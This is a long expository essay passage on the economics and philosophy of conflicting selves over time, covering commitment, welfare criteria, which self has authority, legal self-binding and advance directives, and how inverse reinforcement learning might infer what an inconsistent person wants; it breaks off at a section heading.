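Adding selves can make unanimity easier to reach. The first deciding self would most like to eat the first fruit now and have all the others wait. Commitment makes it wait for the first fruit too, a loss of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 however long the tree lives. When nobody commits, the later selves eat every later fruit too soon, and the first deciding self loses 0.4 × (2 − 1) = 0.4 on each. With two decision points there is no later fruit to eat too soon, but with three there is one. The first deciding self then prefers commitment, because it loses 0.2 instead of 0.4. The arithmetic resembles Ainslie's bundling, in which a person gives up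 a little today because the same choice also settles later occasions.

When ripe fruit is worth twice as much as unripe, the first deciding self prefers commitment if β is greater than 1 divided by the number of decision points. With a β of 0.1, there must be at least eleven decision points. If ripe fruit is worth only a third more than unripe, a β of 0.4 requires at least six.

Whether every self agrees can also depend on how later selves feel about past pleasures. Choices can't reveal these feelings, since nobody can choose their own past. Economists often assume that selves don't care about the past. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this assumption has an odd consequence. Saving everything for the last day counts as a Pareto optimum, even for someone with no present bias, because any other plan would make the last self worse off.

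Caliendo and Findley instead try a range of weights for past pleasures. The weight makes no difference for the tree, because only the first deciding self might object to commitment, and it has no past consumption to value. The weight does matter in their other example, in which a person divides a cake between several days and tends to eat it too quickly. For values of β from 0.2 to 0.8, every self prefers commitment once there are four to six days, provided the selves ignore the past or discount it as they do the future. If they count past pleasures in full, every self prefers commitment only once there are eight or nine days, because later selves then value the large early slices.

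The result requires the selves to care about one another. If each cared only about its own consumption, any change would leave at least one of them worse off. Caliendo and Findley also assume that the selves are sophisticated. A naive self expects one future and gets another, and it isn't clear which of the two should determine its welfare.

Even when every self prefers commitment to impatience, the selves may disagree about which plan is best. The table shows what three plans are worth to each self when there are four decision points and three fruits, and the selves also give past pleasures a weight of 0.4.

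| Self | Let all three ripen | Eat the first unripe and let the others ripen | Eat all three unripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting self | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| First deciding self | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Second deciding self | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Third deciding self | 3.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Fourth deciding self | 3.6 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

Every self prefers either of the first two plans to the third. But the planting self prefers to let all the fruit ripen and the first deciding self prefers to eat one now, so the criterion can't choose between those two plans. Caliendo and Findley's result is a good answer to the complaint that commitment must sacrifice the later selves to the first, but it doesn't show that the earliest self's plan should take priority over the others that every self would accept. The criterion also doesn't help with a single dessert or cigarette, where the self who gives up the pleasure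 may get too little in return to agree.

### Counting only choices that don't conflict

Bernheim and Rangel try to judge welfare directly from choices, without separate selves. They count one option as better than another only if it is "unambiguously chosen" over the other, meaning that the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This must hold regardless of when the person chooses or how the options are presented. Such circumstances may affect what a person chooses, but a policymaker shouldn't treat them as part of what the person gets.

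This criterion never overrules a choice, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion with this property ranks more options. It also rules out cycles in which moving from x to y, from y to z and from z back to x would each count as an improvement. For a person whose choices never conflict, it gives the same results as standard economics.

The criterion's main weakness is that it may rank very few outcomes. The hyperbolic chooser picks the 100 when choosing ten days ahead but the 50 when choosing on the day, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. It can even fail to rank two outcomes when every self prefers the same one.

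In the tree with three decision points, suppose the first deciding self can either lock in unripe fruit, which it values at 1.4, or leave the first fruit and let the second self choose. The second self can have ripe fruit in both remaining periods, or a treat worth 3 immediately and nothing afterwards. It values the ripe fruit at 2 + 0.8 = 2.8, so it would take the treat. The first self values that treat at only 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so it locks in the unripe fruit. The person has chosen unripe fruit when ripe fruit was available, so ripe fruit isn't unambiguously better.

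Because the criterion counts every possible sequence of choices, including contrived ones like this, it is hard for an option to qualify as unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel show that for a quasi-hyperbolic person, the option's value must still be greater when β is applied again for every period of delay. With periods of a day, a β of 0.95 and a δ of 1, a reward thirty days away would have to be about 4.7 times as large as an immediate one to qualify. Yet the same person choosing between the two today would wait for a reward just over 5 per cent larger. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion may be useful only for problems with short horizons, such as brief procrastination, and not for retirement saving.

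To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel propose disregarding choices that people make when they misunderstand what is available. For example, American visitors to Britain often look the wrong way before stepping into the road. Bernheim and Rangel disregard addicts' cue-triggered choices for a similar reason.

Leaving out mistaken choices works well for the pedestrian because nobody thinks the pedestrian wanted to be hit by a car. For the diner, economists could still disagree about which choice to leave out. One could exclude the choice at the table as a failure of self-control, while another could exclude the noon choice because the diner wasn't hungry enough to appreciate the dessert. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle this, and hope that psychology and neuroscience will identify failures to process information. But even a brain scan showing that the diner was hungry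 at eight wouldn't show whether hunger had distorted the diner's judgment or informed it.

They also consider counting only choices in which a person settles a whole plan at one moment, and excluding those made in stages. The best way to spread a fixed sum over time is then the one the first self prefers, which gives extra weight to that self's own consumption. If the first period is short, this comes close to the long-run criterion. The first self's preference decides because only its ranking of complete plans is fully known. Each later self might care about the past in ways that nobody can discover. Not knowing what the later selves want seems a weak reason to favor the first.

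In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim wrote that his views had changed considerably and that he no longer fully agreed with all his earlier positions. He thought a reader of the literature might get the impression that this branch of economics had become "a bit of free for all".

### Is there a rational person inside?

Leaving out a person's mistakes when judging their welfare is a form of what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification, which means working out what the person would have preferred without errors of reasoning. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this idea to defend "nudges", which steer people by changing how options appear without removing any of them. Their standard is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Ludwig and colleagues propose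 a similar target, which they call "reflective equilibrium", for algorithms.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that preference purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Its supporters use psychology to explain people's errors, but they don't explain how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

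To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is more prominent on the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but unlimited knowledge, perfect reasoning and complete self-control. If SuperReasoner works out that fruit is better, he will eat it. But he may know everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake and still have no way to work out which matters more. Like Joe, he would then feel drawn to whichever was more prominent, and taking it would break no rule of reasoning. In that case, removing Joe's errors wouldn't reveal a hidden preference between cake and fruit.

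The argument also applies to people whose wishes change over time. A diner with complete self-control could carry out either the noon plan or the evening one, but would still need some other basis for choosing between them. In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose unhealthy ones in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, than after lunch. The time of day when they chose doesn't seem a good reason to want a different snack next week, but that doesn't show whether choosing the apple or choosing the Mars bar is the mistake.

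Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are fairly clear mistakes, such as paying more for identical energy because the tariffs are complicated. They also think it may be reasonable to model drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit as having two systems. Their critique therefore seems strongest for people who are undecided, and weaker for those who consistently regret what they do.

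Hausman has disputed the claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied to him in *‘On the Econ within’*. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On this view, an economist can look for a coherent version of someone's preferences without assuming that the person has a perfect reasoner inside. This may answer the objection about psychology, but it doesn't tell us what is best for the diner, who could become coherent by giving up either preference.

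Infante and colleagues would allow economists to adjust inconsistent preferences to make a model usable, provided they don't claim to have discovered what the person really wants. They also suggest giving up preferences as the standard altogether. Under the opportunity criterion Robert Sugden proposed in 2004, people are better off when they have more options, whatever they choose. This criterion is better suited to advising citizens on what to ask of their government than to advising a benevolent planner. People who know that their choices depend on circumstances may still want public officials to respect those choices.

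The opportunity criterion avoids having to pick a self, but it fits badly with commitment. Schelling's hotel guest, who wants a room without a television, is asking for fewer options. A defender of the criterion could say that being able to book such a room is an opportunity too, but using it when booking removes the opportunity to watch the late film that night, and counting options doesn't show which of the two matters more.

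Instant credit raises a similar problem. In Laibson's model, it gives consumers more options, but a moderately present-biased consumer would have to be paid to accept it. By the opportunity criterion, this consumer would be better off with the credit even without the payment.

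## Does any self have the authority to speak for the person?

A doctor may know that a patient needs an operation, but the patient can still refuse it. Similarly, the self who plans to skip dessert may be right about what is good for the person without having the authority to decide for the whole person. Authority also differs from strength, since a person may give in to a craving every evening only because it is strong. When someone asks for opposite things at different times, anyone who wants to respect their wishes has to know which request has authority.

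### Ahab and the hot iron

Schelling opens his 1982 lectures with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg, and three seamen hold him down while the ship's blacksmith brings a red-hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab begs them not to burn him. He speaks clearly and knows what will happen if they leave the wound open, but they ignore him. Later in the film, he shows no sign of resenting them.

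Schelling first thought this was an easy case. He sorts many others by what is affecting the person. Some people seem to lack something, like the sleeper who won't get up, or someone freezing in the winter woods who feels drowsy, not cold, and refuses to move. Others are overexcited by drugs, success or relief, and need restraining. Anger, infatuation or patriotism can make one value dominate all the rest. A puzzle or a late film can capture someone's attention, and panic can stop them from jumping off the high board. He also includes appetites, such as those for food and tobacco, and failures to persevere, such as giving up piano practice.

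The easy cases are mostly those in which a bystander can point to something the person can't consider at the moment but soon will. The sleeper, for example, can't picture what being late for work will be like. Cases of appetite and perseverance are harder to judge. Schelling notes that not everybody is more likeable sober than drunk, and that some attempts to quit smoking are so likely to fail that it would be better to stop trying. People who could bind themselves to daily exercise might end up bored and regret it. A mother and daughter may disagree about what counts as too thin, and some anorexic girls who learned to control their weight by vomiting can no longer stop.

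Even in the easy cases, whoever judges between the selves isn't neutral. Schelling asks whether the self who sets the alarm fully appreciates how unpleasant it is to get out of bed. He answers yes, but points out that he isn't in bed. "I write only when I am awake", he warns, so nobody speaks for the self who would rather sleep. Bystanders also have their own interests. Schelling no longer smokes, so he prefers that people near him don't smoke either.

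Schelling comes to doubt his verdict on Ahab. He is sure that in Ahab's place he would want the hot iron that would save his life, but he can be so fearless because nobody is about to burn him. He concludes that he can't weigh an hour of agony against the rest of his own life, just as he couldn't weigh one man's agony against another man's life. When he tries, he finds himself giving in to the pain. He therefore stops trying so that he can stay on the side of the Ahab who wants to live, a choice he describes as taking sides.

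Without a "superself" to referee, a person has no agreed way to weigh the two selves' wishes. The selves can hardly negotiate either, because they are never present together. Schelling describes a patient who pleads at night to be allowed to die, and at midday is relieved that nobody listened. The night self may be in agony that the day self forgets, or in a gloom that lifts at dawn. Schelling suggests that looking for the authentic self may be a mistake, because both could be authentic, like conjoined twins who live or die together but don't share their pain. A bystander would then have to be fair to both selves instead of identifying the authentic one.

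When Schelling discussed such cases with people, their answers depended on how he described them. They sided with life when he described someone who strongly wants to live at one time and strongly wants to die at another. But he thinks many real patients have a lasting preference for death and a horror of dying, which makes them more like Ahab, because they must go through a brief ordeal to get relief.

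### Grounds for siding with one self

People do take sides between the selves, though, and can usually say why. Their reasons can be tested on a smoker who is trying to quit but wants a cigarette every evening, and on a dieter who starves for most of the week and occasionally gives in to hunger and eats a proper meal. The dieter's restraint has become harmful, but people can have the authority to harm themselves, so a reason that favours the restraint isn't necessarily wrong. The dieter's case still helps to show whether a reason identifies the self that speaks for the person or merely favours self-denial.

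Many people would trust whichever self is calmer and better informed, but these can be different selves. A smoker can think about cancer and money on a quiet morning, and of little but a cigarette in the evening. But in the morning they aren't in withdrawal, and may appreciate it no better than Schelling at his desk appreciates the iron. In the evening, they may still know the risks perfectly well. A dieter plans calmly and panics at the table, where their hunger gives them some accurate information about what their body needs. Information seems a better guide than calmness, because a starving person who believes they are overweight is mistaken however calm they are. However, it can't settle the disagreement when both selves already know the facts.

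A preference might instead have authority because it lasts. The smoker spends most of the day wanting to quit and perhaps an hour wanting to smoke. Schelling reports that Elster proposed identifying the authentic self by how the two selves behave. Typically one plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, who thinks only about the present episode. This difference supports the smoker's resolution, but it supports the dieter's restraint even more strongly, because the dieter plans every meal and keeps no food in the house, while the wish to eat is brief and unplanned. Yet that restraint could be an obsession, since an obsession can also last for years and be very well organised.

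The sailors might say that Ahab would thank them later. Schelling points out that if someone hurt one person to save another's life, thanks from the person saved wouldn't show that the act was right. He also imagines thanking the people who burned his leg, then hearing that his other leg needs burning too. He wonders whether he would withdraw his thanks for fear that they would take it as permission.

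Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines this kind of appeal to later feelings. "I'll be glad I did it" looks like a good reason to work on a paper instead of going to the cinema. But a fourteen-year-old who has a baby will love the child and be glad that it exists, and this doesn't show that she should have a baby now. She can also expect to be glad if she waits. The same reasoning can therefore support two incompatible choices, so it must sometimes fail. Harman sets aside gladness that is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence, such as the gladness of someone who takes a drug that makes them happy with terrible decisions.

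The smoker can pass a stricter test, because they will probably be glad if they quit and may well be sorry if they don't. The dieter may be glad either way, because they will be glad that they ate if they recover, and may be proud of every meal they skipped if they don't. One could dismiss that pride as unreasonable, as Harman's restriction allows, but would then need another way to tell which of the dieter's attitudes to trust.

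People also have attitudes to their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that they didn't. Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, citing the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, holds that a desire becomes more authentically a person's own if they endorse it on reflection. This explains why a friend can refuse the smoker a cigarette without feeling like a bully. But a dieter who has absorbed other people's idea of a good body may reflect on their restraint at length and endorse it every time, perhaps more wholeheartedly than anything else in their life. Korsgaard quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint that people follow custom even in their pleasures, until "the mind itself is bowed to the yoke". The dieter could also reflect on the standards behind their endorsement, but they may have absorbed those from other people too.

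These tests give the same result for the smoker, which is probably why so few people hesitate over that case. For the dieter, only the test of accurate information counts clearly against restraint. Anyone who applies these tests assumes that one self already has authority and that the task is to find it. Some philosophers think instead that people create this authority as they decide and act.

### One body and one life to lead

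Korsgaard was replying to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that a person's existence consists of a brain, a body and a series of connected events, with no deeper fact that makes someone one person throughout. Korsgaard grants this for the sake of argument, but she thinks people still have to regard themselves as single agents for practical reasons.

Some people have had surgery that cut the nerves joining the two halves of their brain, and in experiments the halves can act independently. One man tried to hug his wife with one hand and fend her off with the other. If the two halves tried to move the body in conflicting ways, neither would achieve anything, so they have to reach a decision because they share one body. Korsgaard thinks the same is true of anyone with conflicting motives. People who deliberate choose between their desires for reasons rather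 than waiting to see which is strongest, so they have to identify with some principle or way of choosing.

The argument applies across time because careers and friendships take years, and even the smallest action extends slightly into the future. Korsgaard concludes that "you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead". She compares a person to a state. People who share a territory and a history may be a nation, but they become a state only when they adopt a way of settling conflicts and treat certain decisions as authoritative. On this view, a smoker who has made quitting part of how they live can take a craving into account without letting it determine what they do.

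The main difficulty is that a tyrant can unify a state, and the dieter's regime unifies their life very effectively. Needing some way to settle conflicts doesn't show which way has authority. Korsgaard can answer that a person's governing principle must be one they can regard as their own, and that views they have examined count for more than views they picked up in childhood and never questioned. This answer denies authority to the dieter's rules if the dieter has never thought about them, but not if the dieter has thought about them and agrees with them.

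Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, doubts that the argument shows a person to be one agent for a whole lifetime. A friendship may last months and a rewarding project a few weeks, so people can have both without being a single agent all their lives. He also argues that even if people must think of themselves as unified in order to deliberate, it doesn't follow that they are unified.

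One of Parfit's examples is a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who expects to inherit land and intends to give it to the peasants. He fears losing his ideals, so he signs a contract to give the land away. He asks his wife to promise to ignore him if he later wants to keep it, because that man will be only his "corrupted later self".

Korsgaard's reply would depend on how the Russian changes. She thinks a person can change drastically and remain the same agent if they bring the change about themselves, but not if something wholly external imposes it. If he thinks again and decides he was wrong about land, he is still leading the same life, and his younger self has no special right to disown him. This answer seems right for someone who has reconsidered. It is less helpful for someone whose ideals fade without any decision, and Korsgaard leaves open what to say about people changed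 by tragedy or trauma.

### Plans and the person who keeps them

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives more weight to plans. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) describes someone who enjoys wine with dinner but wants to work afterwards. They have a policy of drinking only one glass, but for a short time each evening they would rather have a second, just this once. Bratman asks how it could be rational to keep to the policy when, at that moment, the person values the second glass more.

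His first answer concerns what he calls agential authority, the authority of attitudes that establish where a person stands. He thinks attitudes get this authority largely by organising a person's thought and action over time. The one-glass policy does that, while tonight's preference for a second glass affects only tonight, so the policy has the better claim to speak for the person.

Bratman's second answer is that plans are useful only if they are fairly stable, so there is a presumption in favour of keeping them. A person's present judgment that it would be better to break the plan normally overrides this presumption, and Bratman calls ignoring that judgment "policy worship". But the judgment does not override the presumption if the person knows that they would regret drinking the second glass and be glad to have refused it.

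Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, argues that a past resolution and a present judgment aren't enough to explain why the resolution should prevail. The person must also care about governing their own life over time. If they care enough about this, keeping the resolution becomes part of what they want now, but if other things matter more to them, the resolution loses its authority. An earlier self therefore can't give orders to a later one. Bratman says that when Ulysses has himself tied to the mast, he manages himself successfully but doesn't govern himself, because the ropes prevent self-governance while the Sirens sing.

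Other philosophers explain the authority of a plan differently. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, argues that someone who forms an intention expects to keep trusting it until they have carried it out, and wants to avoid later wondering how they could have trusted it. Gold, in *Guard against temptation*, asks how anyone can be motivated to follow a plan they currently judge to be wrong. She answers that a person can identify either with the self of the moment or with the person over time, and the two may judge differently.

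The dieter is a problem for Bratman too. Their policy organises their life more than most people's policies do, they care about keeping it, and they expect to regret every meal. Bratman can reply that the presumption in favour of a policy holds only while the person doesn't distrust how they arrived at it. A dieter who realises that their rules grew out of fear has a reason to drop them. If they never realise this, the rules still seem to speak for them on Bratman's account. He would accept this up to a point, because he asks what is rational given a person's own commitments and treats criticism of those commitments separately. A friend could therefore agree that the dieter's restraint expresses where they stand and still think the dieter needs help.

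### Only a settlement among interests

In Ainslie's account, nothing within a person has authority beyond the current settlement among their interests. A smoker's resolution to quit has authority as long as enough of their interests depend on it, and it can lose that authority after a few lapses.

Bratman objects to the idea that selves at different times strike a bargain, because the earlier self won't be there to see whether the later one keeps it. He instead compares a person to the generations who build a cathedral, each continuing the last one's work. Ainslie's reply to a similar complaint about punishment also answers Bratman's objection, since the risk of losing confidence can sustain cooperation without anyone returning to enforce the bargain.

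The more serious objection is that a settlement shows which interests are powerful, not which are entitled to decide. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper uses a dieter called Irene to illustrate a related theory by Edward McClennen. Irene's earlier self expects to abandon her diet and considers asking her dentist to wire her jaw shut.

| Outcome | Irene when she plans | Irene when she is tempted |
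|---|---|---|
| She keeps to the diet | 5 | 3 |
| The dentist wires her jaw shut | 4 | 1 |
| She abandons the diet | 1 | 5 |

Both selves prefer keeping to the diet over having the jaw wired, so both could gain from a rule that makes the dentist unnecessary. When Irene is tempted, however, the dentist hasn't wired her jaw, and she could get her payoff of 5 by eating. McClennen's theory requires her to keep to the diet anyway, and Piper suggests that she might do so out of gratitude and relief. But the later Irene accepts the deal only because the earlier one could have done something worse to her. The payoffs don't depend on whether the diet is good for her, so the same deal could keep a starving person from eating.

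Ainslie and Monterosso offer a way to criticise a settlement. They distinguish rationality as consistency from rationality as getting the goods that one would choose from the greatest distance in time. A person can be consistent and still miss those goods, as when a dieter's rules shut out more reward than they protect. This standard doesn't give the long-range interest any authority over the others, because it remains one interest among many. Ainslie could reply that anyone who asks for more is looking for an authority that never existed. If he is right, there may be no fact about who speaks for a person whose interests haven't reached a settlement.

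### Asking a court to hold you to it

Someone who distrusts their later self might want the law to hold them to their earlier decision, but in 1982 Schelling found that American law almost never would. People who went to a weight-loss farm couldn't authorise the staff to hold them after they asked to leave. They could agree to pay only if the staff managed to keep them, but they couldn't sue the staff afterwards for letting them go. Nor could anyone write a will they couldn't later change. Joining the army was binding, but only because the army had its own interest in the contract.

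A contract needs a second party because whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it. Someone who promises themselves never to smoke can therefore cancel the promise whenever they want a cigarette. Schelling calls such a promise a vow, a term he owes to the legal scholar Charles Fried. Courts won't enforce a vow, though religious orders may hold their members to one. Legislators rely more on delay, which can outlast an impulse without anyone having to decide which self is authentic.

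Schelling sees a gap here, since the law recognises that freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself to other people. He imagines smokers giving the police permanent permission to search their homes for cigarettes, or drinkers joining a register of people whom bars may not serve. But he also warns that the wrong self might act first and secure a legal right to keep liquor in the office. A smoker who has sworn off cigarettes for life might learn that they are dying and have no reason left to abstain, and it would be hard to design an exemption that others couldn't abuse.

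The objection that appeals to Schelling most is that people may be pressured into making "voluntary" vows. A Los Angeles judge offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to sterilisation, which would spare her six months in prison. Employers, schools and spouses could make similar demands if such vows were legally available. Schelling recommends cautious experiments and expects it to take years or generations to find a reasonable approach. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1984) thought that the law was probably right to stay out of most of these disputes, but that friends couldn't do the same.

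The American judge Richard Posner reaches a similar difficulty from economics. In *Are We One Self or Multiple Selves?* (1997), he describes a current self and a future-oriented self, much like Shefrin and Thaler's doer and planner, but gives neither priority. Someone who turns down a risky, exciting job for a dull, secure one may care too much about the future. If the selves have equal standing, a court that holds someone to a promise they no longer want to keep can't claim to be enforcing what the person really wants.

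Giving the selves equal standing can also justify interference. *Posner's Two Arguments for Forced Saving*, a critical post on Mises Wire, quotes Posner's view that compulsory retirement saving gives the old self a "voice" in the young self's decisions. A Wilson Quarterly review of his book *Aging and Old Age* explains that, in his theory, the young self is the trustee of a body that the old self will later occupy. The reviewer thought the theory explained too little to justify such a "bizarre disassembling of the person". The theory also leaves lawmakers to guess what the old self would say.

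Some American courts have treated a person who has changed as a different self who deserves protection from earlier agreements, mainly in disputes about embryos, surrogacy and parentage. They seem to think such choices are too central to a person's life for ordinary contract rules. But the choices were presumably just as central to the earlier self who made the agreement.

Advance directives, in which people state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide, usually favour the earlier self. Dworkin, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, contrasts two ways to see someone with dementia. One emphasises their present situation and capacities, and the other considers their life as a whole, with the dementia as part of it. The second view gives a directive more weight. But *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that a directive loses moral authority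 if the patient is only weakly connected to the person who wrote it.

In psychiatry, unlike in dementia care, the person who wrote the directive often recovers and has to live with the result. In 1982, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser analysed a proposal for voluntary commitment contracts, in which patients authorise a psychiatrist to have them committed during a later episode, even if they refuse at the time. Schelling called such contracts in some ways the epitome of his subject. He also noted that they affect constitutional rights, including the right to travel and the protection against involuntary servitude, so an arrangement that seemed best for these patients might conflict with principles that protect many others.

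Some jurisdictions have since allowed limited versions. In Washington State, for example, people can choose while they are well whether they will be able to revoke a mental health directive if they later become incapacitated. Such a law doesn't require anyone to rank the two selves, because it lets clinicians set aside the later refusal on the ground that the patient can't make the decision. That reasoning wouldn't cover a smoker who simply wants a cigarette, or Ahab just before the iron touched him.

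## Can a machine learn what a divided person wants from what they do?

People seldom leave a music service or a digital assistant a record of what they want, as they do in an advance directive, so it has to work out their wishes from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine learns to act in ways that score highly. In the inverse version, the machine observes someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

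The search needs an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they do. Researchers usually assume that people tend to choose the best option but sometimes slip at random. The probability of each action is then proportional to

e^(α × value of the action)

where a higher α means fewer slips.

Suppose someone resolves each morning to skip chocolate but eats it almost every night. If they wanted to skip it and slipped only at random, they would skip it on most nights. Because they rarely do, a machine that assumes lapses are random infers that they want the chocolate, and more nights of data make this conclusion look more certain.

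### Three explanations for the same chocolate

The person may really want the chocolate. They may instead be present-biased, with a β of 0.5, so that at night they give the later harm only half its weight. Or they may think the harm is half as bad as it is.

| Explanation | Pleasure | Later harm | Harm as it counts at night | Value of eating at night | Pleasure minus actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
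| They want it | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| They are present-biased | 5 | 8 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| They misjudge its effects | 5 | 8 | 4 | 1 | −3 |

If α is 3 and skipping the chocolate is worth 0, all three explanations predict that the person will eat it on about 95 per cent of nights. Watching the person for more nights cannot show which explanation is right, although one is a reason to buy more chocolate, another to lock it away and the third to explain its effects.

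The morning resolutions are some evidence for present bias, but they also fit the other explanations. A person who wants the chocolate may resolve to give it up because they feel they ought to, or to please their partner. A person who misjudges its effects may remember in the morning how badly they slept, then forget by evening. They could even be making the mistake in the morning, by exaggerating the harm.

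### Building the conflict into the model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for more of these explanations. They imagined people walking through a small town to find a meal. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop just before she gets there. A simple liking for doughnuts doesn't explain this well, because another branch of the same shop is closer to where she started. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

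In their model, a person may discount hyperbolically and be either naive or sophisticated about it. The program calculates how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates, error rates and degrees of self-knowledge are, given the route. Alice's route implies that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop.

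In another example, someone eats doughnuts on two trips out of three and takes the long route to the café on the third. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. A version without inconsistent discounting infers that they prefer doughnuts and can explain the café trip only as a random error.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the split was too close to even to strongly support the program's answer. Other participants, who had no background information about Alice or Beth, offered explanations that had nothing to do with temptation. For example, Alice may not have known that the nearer branch was open, and Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The program also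 rated such explanations as plausible.

The program had to assume that any inconsistency took the form of hyperbolic discounting. It also defined a person's preferences as the values they would have without discounting, much as O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run criterion does. So it could estimate how strongly the doughnut shop tempted a person, but Evans and colleagues had already decided that this temptation wasn't part of what the person wanted.

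Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, instead modeled a person as two selves that exist at the same time. An impulsive system values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while a reflective system values them at −1 and 1. The reflective system makes the choice, but incurs a penalty of ψ for each unit of reward it denies the impulsive one. Choosing kale is therefore worth 1 − ψ and choosing the doughnut is worth −1, so the person eats the doughnut if ψ is above 2. The penalty is smaller if the snack is for tomorrow, because the impulsive system discounts the future more steeply. In Peysakhovich's simulation, the discount factors per period are 0.6 for the impulsive system and 0.99 for the reflective one. With these values, someone with a ψ of 3 would order kale for tomorrow but eat a doughnut today.

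In the simulation, people moved around a grid that contained a doughnut and kale. Those who started next to the doughnut ate it, and many who started further away walked around it to reach the kale. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred that they liked doughnuts, so an assistant relying on it would have offered them a doughnut rather than nothing. A method that allowed for two systems correctly attributed the liking for doughnuts only to the impulsive one.

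This success depended on simulated data and on Peysakhovich giving the program the true discount rates and the form of the conflict. In one test, the program used the incorrect assumption that the impulsive system didn't anticipate being restrained later, and it made much the same mistakes about the person as the standard method had. Peysakhovich acknowledges that calling the reflective system's goals the person's true goals was also an assumption.

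### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Could a machine learn people's biases as well as their goals, without anyone specifying the biases beforehand? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function, R, combined with a "planner", p, which is everything that turns goals into actions, including reasoning, biases and mistakes. (This planner isn't Shefrin and Thaler's far-sighted one.) If π is the person's behaviour, then

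p(R) = π

An observer sees only the person's behaviour, π. For any reward function R, some planner p produces that behaviour, such as one that ignores R and eats chocolate every night. Watching for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Without further assumptions, a machine built to serve this person can't rule out that, judged by the person's goals, its actions are at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

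Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. By this measure, some absurd explanations do very well:

- The person has no goals, and their planner just produces their behaviour.
- The person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they pursue it perfectly.
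- The person's only goal is to avoid doing what they do, and they fail every time.

Each of these explanations can be written as a program only slightly longer than one for the behaviour itself. No explanation can be much shorter than that, since it has to generate the same behaviour. A sensible explanation, such as that the person cares about their health but is present-biased about food, probably needs extra detail about how strong the bias is in each situation.

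Preferring the simplest explanation of behavior doesn't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. Someone who wants to be healthy and pursues health imperfectly behaves just like someone who wants to be ill but tends to choose actions that prevent illness. Reversing both the goal and the planner barely lengthens the program that describes the person.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, provided the programming language is reasonable. They only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer. As evidence, they point out that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. They also note that irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, a difference that a full account of someone's biases would have to include. This evidence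 only partly supports the conjecture, because disagreement about rationality doesn't establish how long the best account of it would be.

 

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge one another. Most of us would assume the chocolate eater's resolutions are sincere, for example, but we can't infer that from what they ate.

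A machine might learn more about what a person wants by examining how they reach a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls an opponent's bet. She may want the money and think her cards are good enough to win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Seeing how she reached her decision could reveal which goal she had, but only to an observer who knew what each step of her thinking represented, which is itself hard to work out for a human brain.

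### What extra assumptions can do

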